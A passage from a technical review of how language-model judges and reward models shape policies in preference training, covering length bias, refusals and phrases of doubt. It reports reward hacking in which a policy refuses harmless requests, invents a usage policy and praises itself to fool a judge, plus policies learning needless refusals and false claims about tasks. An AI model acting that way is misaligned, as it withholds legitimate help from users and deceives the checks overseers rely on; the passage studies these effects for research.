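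Another approach changes the reward model's training examples but not its design. Liu, Xiong and colleagues add pairs that include answers written for other prompts. An answer written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts tie. The same long or heavily formatted answer now wins when it is on topic and loses when it is not, so its length no longer predicts the outcome. The ties teach the model that length and formatting don't make an answer better when neither answer addresses the question.

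The researchers used DPO to train one policy on labels from an ordinary reward model and another on labels from the corrected one. The first scored 33.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and the second scored 52.5%. This supports the view that reward models pick up features unrelated to the question, but the method targets all such features at once, so the gain can't be attributed to correcting length bias alone.

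Singhal and colleagues had tried a similar mixing of prompts, with uneven results. The correlation between reward and length fell in all three settings (from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT), and the reward models lost no accuracy. WebGPT answers grew to only 139 tokens instead of 230. On RLCD, however, the policy wrote longer answers than under ordinary training (112 tokens against 94).

They also balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the policy's answers were then shorter than the starting model's (148 tokens against 203), and the simulated annotators preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. On RLCD, a reward model trained on the balanced data still had a correlation of 0.62 between reward and answer length. Balancing did not remove the length bias there, which fits the finding that reward models learn most from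 a small set of easy examples.

### Rescaling the reward

GR³, the correction that Li and colleagues applied to Qwen3, leaves the reward model untouched and adjusts each reward as training runs:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $R$ is the original reward, $\ell$ the answer's length, $\bar{\ell}$ the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt, and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction. Because the correction compares an answer's length with the average for its own prompt, hard questions can still have longer answers than easy ones.

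The more obvious correction is to subtract a penalty for each word, but a policy can then gain by writing very short answers, even bad ones. Singhal and colleagues saw training fail in two of their three settings when they added a length penalty. Dividing the reward by length avoids this, because shortening a worthless answer, whose reward is near zero, gains almost nothing, while shortening a good answer gains more.

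For the chat models, $\alpha$ was only 0.00133, so doubling an answer from average length lowered its reward by about 0.13%. This small penalty was enough, possibly because the study used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the gap between an answer's score and a reference answer's score into a reward between 0 and 1.

When a policy's answers are about as good as the reference, another point of raw score raises the reward by 0.23, while doubling the length lowers it by only 0.0013. Once an answer leads by six points, another point adds only 0.0016, about as much as doubling the length takes away. The length correction therefore has little effect until the policy scores well, when it begins to affect which answers earn the higher reward. Li and colleagues observed this pattern in training, where answers grew longer at first and became shorter once performance had levelled off.

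The result suggests that the extra length came from the reward model's bias toward long answers and contributed little to the score. Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with half as many words as it used after ordinary training, when it scored 90.6, even though the judge could have rewarded length. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that a judge's preference for longer answers levels off. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter answers improve training because the reward is spread over fewer irrelevant words.

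### Pairs matched for length

A developer who uses judge labels directly has no reward model to correct, but can discard pairs whose answers differ much in length. Qian tried this after the collapse to 75 characters, using 90 pairs whose answers differed by at most 30 characters. The median answer still shrank, to 170 characters in the paper's text and 121 in its results table.

Qian attributes the shorter answers to the judge's preference for a conversational style, which tends to be brief. Matching lengths removed the direct reward for short answers, but the policy still learned the style and so became briefer. The judge had also chosen the shorter answer in 62% of pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters.

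What helped was an extra training term that raises the probability of the chosen answers themselves:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - w\,\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

Here $y^+$ is the chosen answer, $|y^+|$ its length and $w$ the weight of the new term. DPO tends to keep widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers. The new term counters this by pulling the policy back towards the chosen answers, most of which were of ordinary length. At $w = 0.1$, the median length recovered to 156 characters according to the table, or 213 according to the text, and the policy still won 77% of comparisons with the starting model. At $w = 0.3$, the answers were longer but lost much of the conversational style.

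The experiment used one very small model, one judge and one kind of text, and the win rates come from 24 pairs. The experiment is still relevant to other features, because a judge's bias toward a feature can affect the policy through a correlated trait even after a developer has balanced the data for that feature.

### Whether the extra words were caveats

None of these measurements includes a count of caveats. Lee and colleagues read their summaries for invented facts and clumsy sentences. Annotators also scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of label. *ODIN*'s student raters considered directness and brevity but reported only which answer was better. Qian counted stock phrases, connectives and repeated passages.

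Li and colleagues give the closest look at the added text, printing two solutions to a math problem about a skater who faces north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. The model trained with GR³ reduces the spin to a quarter turn, checks it once and answers "east". The model from ordinary training also finds the quarter turn early, but it keeps returning to whether a right turn is clockwise, writes "wait, hold on" several times and never gives a final answer. This is a single example of private reasoning, where the reward was for correct answers, so it isn't evidence that chat models learn to voice doubt to users.

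A developer could use existing outputs to test whether caveats spread mainly because answers grow longer. If so, Qwen3-8B's answers should contain many more caveats after ordinary training than before, and far fewer after training with GR³. If the reward model rewarded caveats regardless of length, the shorter answers would keep them and drop other content.

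## Training runs in which answers grow more cautious or more confident

Few studies measure caution directly in training runs, and their results differ on whether it rises or falls. Models trained on a language-model judge's verdicts have become preachy, refused harmless requests and stopped answering whole categories of questions they could answer. Preference training also seems to make models drop expressions of doubt. The same model can refuse more and express less doubt, because refusals and expressions of doubt tend to appear in answers to different kinds of request.

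### Preachy replies from written principles

*Constitutional AI* (2022), the paper that introduced RLAIF, already reported a change in tone. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted a model that would handle harmful requests well without any human labels about harm. They sampled two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. For each pair, a language model chose the better answer under a principle drawn at random from 16 they had written, for example by picking the less harmful one. They mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and trained the policy against it.

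Bai and colleagues found that when training went on too long, the policy became "overly harsh" towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance to most of its replies. They treat this as over-optimisation. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, the policy said no and explained why, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." This reassurance is padding rather than a caveat, since it neither limits a claim nor warns of anything. The reward model presumably scored it highly because caring language tends to be preferred under principles about harm.

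Bai and colleagues describe several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers, and used all 16 principles instead of one. They also kept the judge's probabilities as soft labels, which worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

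The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the limit matters. A label of 99% corresponds to a gap between hidden scores of

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.6 \qquad\text{whereas a label of 60\% gives}\qquad \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.41$$

If one feature, such as a reassuring phrase, accounted for the whole gap, training at $\beta = 1$ would multiply its odds by 99 in one case and 1.5 in the other. Bai and colleagues judged the remedies by reading samples and give no counts of stock phrases, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

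Anthropic's earlier policy, trained on human labels for harm, had a different problem. It often answered sensitive questions with canned replies such as "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's instruction that crowdworkers choose the more harmless answer, since few answers are more harmless than an empty refusal. They report that the policy trained on a model's labels was almost never evasive.

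This comparison does not isolate the effect of using model labels instead of human ones. The researchers aimed to eliminate evasive answers, and they started the AI-feedback policy from a model fine-tuned on answers that a language model had revised to remove harmful content. Those revised answers were already rarely evasive. The policies trained on human labels started from a plain pretrained model.

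### Refusals that deceive the judge

A policy can also learn to refuse because refusals score well. Liu and colleagues trained small policies against Qwen3 judges and checked them with GPT-OSS-120B. They found an extreme case of this among the runs whose judges reasoned before scoring. With judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

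The researchers read about 100 answers from one of these policies, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The model consistently declined the request, claimed it was forbidden by a usage policy that the model had made up to fit, and added an assessment that called the refusal correct. One refused request was for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented rule as real in its written reasoning and gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

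The judging prompt already contained a rule against answers written to win a high score, because Liu and colleagues had seen such answers in early runs. They reworded the prompt several times to target this strategy, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it.

The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts, which are mostly demanding technical requests. A score of 50 means a model matches the baseline.

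| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.5 | 47.9 |

The policy trained with the pointwise judge had learned to refuse. It won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5 did, although it was a much smaller model. It did far worse on hard prompts, perhaps because they often have a solution that a judge can check. For that part of the benchmark, the judge is also instructed to write its own answer before comparing the two it is given.

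GPT-OSS-120B's weakness probably reached the policy through the judge's training. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the reasoning judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. When they skipped this step and trained the judges only on its scores, the resulting policies fooled the judges that trained them but not GPT-OSS-120B. The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost equally well either way (alpha of 0.86 with imitation, 0.85 without), so a test of agreement would not have revealed the difference. Imitating the reasoning may have taught the judge to accept the same false arguments, which the policy then learned to produce.

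These runs show that a judge can reward an answer for seeming cautious without checking whether caution was needed. This fits the leniency toward ethical refusals that Pasch found in GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. But Liu and colleagues did not test a refusal without the invented rule and the self-praise, so their results can't show how much the refusal itself contributed.

Refusing does not seem to have been essential, since the policy trained with a pairwise judge scored even higher, mainly by adding requirements that the user had never stated, satisfying them, and praising its own answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own. Both policies made false statements about the task, which the judges accepted as true.

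Two other policies, based on Qwen models, learned to refuse less successfully and did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models. Reinforcement learning can only amplify replies that a model sometimes gives, so there are fewer refusals to reinforce in a model that seldom refuses.

The result provides little evidence about ordinary caveats. An answer that addresses the request and ends with a warning contains no false rule against answering for the judge to accept. Liu and colleagues did not report how often disclaimers or uncertainty markers appeared in any policy's answers.

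### Questions that a strict judge teaches a model to avoid

Refusals can become more common during training even when they aren't written to impress a judge. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or to reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Across 814 runs they varied the grader, using answer keys, prompted judges, and artificial graders whose errors they chose.

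The reward makes it possible to work out when answering pays. Let $p$ be the chance that the policy's answer is right, $s$ the chance that the grader accepts a right answer, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Answering beats "I don't know" when

$$p\,s + (1-p)\,f > 0.5$$

A perfect grader accepts every right answer and no wrong ones ($s = 1$, $f = 0$), so the policy should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the grader accepts more than half of the wrong answers and at least as large a share of the right ones, answering always has a higher expected reward than not answering. If it accepts fewer than half of the right answers to some kind of question, and no larger a share of the wrong ones, answering that kind of question always has a lower expected reward than not answering, however sure the policy is.

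Yue and Vance observed both extremes with the same judge, Qwen3.5-9B, which saw no reference answer. At its default threshold it accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything. Llama then gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, against 11 after training with the answer key. To teach the policies to abstain, the researchers raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained models' answers. The judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it assigned that answer a 96% probability of being correct.

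The policies learned to refuse questions about former states. Yue and Vance tested them on the capitals of 270 such states, none of which appeared in training. The table covers policies trained on PopQA, a set of factual questions. "True reward" scores new answers against the truth, with 100 for always answering correctly and 50 for always saying "I don't know".

| Grader | Llama's true reward | Known former-state capitals that Llama refuses | The same for Qwen |
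|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% | 0% |
| Judge, default threshold | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Judge, accepts 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% | 15% |
| Judge, accepts 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% | 82% |
| The model's own majority answer | 82.9 | 11% | 9% |

Llama had answered 187 of these questions correctly before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policies trained with strict judges gave the right capital for 90% to 95% of the questions they had refused, so training had left most of that knowledge intact.

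At the strict threshold, the judges accepted 13% to 45% of the models' right answers about former states and 54% to 92% of those about present-day states. The break-even point is 50%, so a policy that can recognise a question about a former state, but can't predict which individual answers the judge will accept, does best by refusing all such questions, even though the judge would accept some of the right answers.

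To show that the verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections and changed only those for the 12 training answers that correctly named a former state's capital. With none of the 12 rejected, Llama declined to name 31% of the capitals it knew. Rejecting four, in a training set of 750 questions, raised this to 85%, and rejecting all 12 raised it to 97%.

Some of the loss came from strictness alone. The researchers trained other policies with the answer key plus random rejections, adjusted so that these policies said "I don't know" as often as the judges' policies did. They refused 50% of the questions about capitals of former states with Llama and 19% with Qwen. Policies trained with the four strict judges, which came from different developers, refused 89% to 98% with Llama and 53% to 82% with Qwen. About half of Llama's loss would therefore have happened with any equally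 strict grader, and the rest came from the judges' shared doubt about former states.

The problem would not have shown up in an overall count of refusals. Policies trained with judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

This isn't evidence that judges like expressions of doubt, because the researchers themselves set the value of "I don't know" at half a point. A judge that prefers confident answers, as most do in the controlled tests, would give it less. Yue and Vance studied only short answers. In a separate attempt with refusals, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so they leave open whether the effect carries over to longer replies.

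Their results on the form of an answer may be more relevant to caveats. A policy memorised the wrong answers that a judge had accepted, but this hardly affected its answers to new questions. A preference for long answers did spread to new questions, in all eight runs that tested it. Yue and Vance say this is because form doesn't depend on the question. A closing disclaimer is also a matter of form, so a judge's preference for disclaimers would probably spread too, including to questions where nobody needs a warning.

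### Preference training and phrases of doubt

Most of the evidence on uncertainty markers suggests that answers grow more confident with training. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, a version fine-tuned on instructions, and a version that had also gone through RLHF. The researchers gave them multiple-choice questions and prompts that invited them to say how sure they were. The base and instruction-tuned models used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, and the RLHF model did the opposite. Llama 2's chat models also used more phrases of certainty, while its base models used more phrases of doubt.

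These comparisons use released models, which may differ in more than one stage of training. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 model still resembled the base model, which suggests that the change came later. When nine chat models from 2023 were tested with the same kinds of prompt, 20% of their answers contained a phrase expressing certainty and 14% contained one expressing doubt. Only 53% of the answers with a phrase expressing certainty were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

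The researchers looked for the cause in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Uncertainty markers appeared in 4.47% of the chosen answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Phrases expressing certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%), so the raters were not favoring confident wording.

The gap in uncertainty markers looks trivial, but the odds formula shows what it could do. Of all the answers with an uncertainty marker, about 47% were chosen. If the markers were the only reason, then

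$$b = \ln\frac{4.47}{5.02} \approx -0.12$$

A policy that starts with markers of doubt in 20% of its answers would end with them in about 7% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 18% at $\beta = 1$. The true effect of the markers could be larger or smaller, because people may use them in answers that are worse for other reasons. The reward model trained on these data penalised doubt far more heavily than the raters appear to have done.

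*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared the confidence that models stated in their answers before and after RLHF. It used five datasets, including maths word problems, science questions and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The RLHF models consistently overstated their confidence. Every reward model tested also gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, some much more strongly than others.

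Much of this work used human preferences, so it can't show what AI labels do. But the judges in EMBER and PolyJudge-Uncertain also marked down uncertain answers, at least when choosing between two correct ones, so training on labels from such judges would probably shift a policy in the same direction. None of these studies trained a policy on AI labels and then counted uncertainty markers.

A model trained to drop phrases such as "I think" sounds sure to its users, even if it never says it is. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 participants saw only the opening words of answers to hard trivia questions and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements almost 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty, and chose to look up about 90% of the answers that opened with an expression of doubt.

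Newer models may behave differently. Liu and Cohan studied uncertainty markers in models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their main prompt told the models to use a marker when uncertain, so the results can't show how often these models would express doubt without being told to.

### Other causes of caution

A chatbot's caution results from several decisions, and a judge's verdicts are only one of them. Lambert lists hedging, over-apologising, refusals of harmless requests and phrases such as "As an AI language model" among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models. He adds that researchers don't yet know which training errors produce which habits.

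Written policies and safety data are plausible causes of overly cautious answers. In an example that Lambert reprints, a user asked Llama 2's chat model how to kill a Linux process (a running program), and the model replied that it couldn't help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Claude 2.1 gave a similar refusal later in 2023. Lambert attributes these failures partly to the developers' data guidelines, which balance safety against other goals, and partly to deployment settings such as the system prompt, a standing instruction given to the model before the user's message. Some chat applications also run separate safety filters that can block a request before it reaches the main model.

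A refusal by a released product can therefore come from a filter or an instruction that had no part in training the model, and comparing two products won't reveal the source. Lambert also reports that such refusals have become less common as developers narrowed the range of harms they train against. If judges' leniency toward refusals were the main cause, we might expect the growing use of AI feedback to have made refusals more common, though better judges and better instructions could hide such an effect.

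Human labellers can also make a model more cautious, as Anthropic's evasive policy shows. People asked to choose the less harmful answer rewarded refusals, and no model acted as judge. Faulty answer keys can have the same effect. On NQ-open, a set of factual questions, Yue and Vance used a key that matched answers against short reference strings, and it rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that their audit counted as right. Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions, and Qwen replied "I don't know" to all of them in four of six runs.

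The text that a model learns from before preference training also affects how much it hedges. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted uncertainty markers in pretraining text, found that their frequency varied by subject, and extended the analysis to four instruction-tuning datasets. A model may therefore hedge in medical answers because medical writing contains hedges, regardless of what a judge later rewards.

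Developers can also use judges to make answers less cautious. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training in which the reward for a harmless prompt is the average of two scores, one from a general reward model that favours helpful answers and one from GPT-5-mini, which checks whether the answer is a refusal. This check counts only direct refusals, so a hedged half-answer could pass, although the reward model might give it a lower score. A separate prompt grades the severity of refusals from 1 to 5, with hedging and partial help at level 2, so researchers can measure whether vaguer refusals have merely replaced outright ones.

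### How to isolate the judge's share

A before-and-after count of caveats can't identify the cause, because the prompts, the starting model, the drift penalty and the reward for length all affect the outcome. The controls that Yue and Vance used suggest a better test. A developer would take one starting model and one set of answer pairs, and train several policies that differ only in the labels:

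| Labels | Difference from the run with the judge's labels |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts, unchanged | – |
| People's votes on the same pairs | Effect of using the judge in place of people |
| The judge's verdicts, with some randomly chosen ones reversed | Effect of changing that many verdicts without targeting caveats |
| The judge's verdicts, edited so that answers with caveats win half of the pairs in which only one answer has a caveat | Effect of the judge's lean on caveats |

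The run with edited labels is the most informative. If models trained on the unchanged and edited verdicts used the same number of caveats, the judge's bias about caveats would not be the cause, and the developer could look at length, the instruction data or the training method. The run with random reversals should reverse as many verdicts as were edited, because noisier labels alone may change a policy.

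Caveats add words, so reversing verdicts on answers with caveats also changes how often longer answers win. The developer could edit only pairs of similar length, or balance length separately and train another policy. Matching length may not be enough, because Qian's policy still grew briefer through a correlated style when the pairs were length-matched.

The starting model should have as little safety training as possible, because a model that already adds disclaimers to most medical answers has little room to add more. But a model that never refuses may give training nothing to amplify. Human raters who receive instructions about harm will label answers differently from those who don't, so the raters and the judge should work from the same written instructions.

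Researchers should count uncertainty markers, disclaimers, vague answers and refusals separately, since a policy can produce more of one and less of another. They should also count them separately for each kind of question. In Yue and Vance's runs, the average refusal rate hid the loss of a whole category. Warnings could likewise become rarer in recipes and more common in answers about medicines while the average stayed the same.

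Such a test takes little compute at a small scale. Each of Yue and Vance's runs took about three hours on one L4, a modest data-centre graphics processor, though their answers were at most 32 tokens long and full chat replies would take longer. Liu and colleagues trained policies on replies of up to 2,048 tokens, and a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on four machines with eight processors each, plus four more machines to run the reasoning judge.
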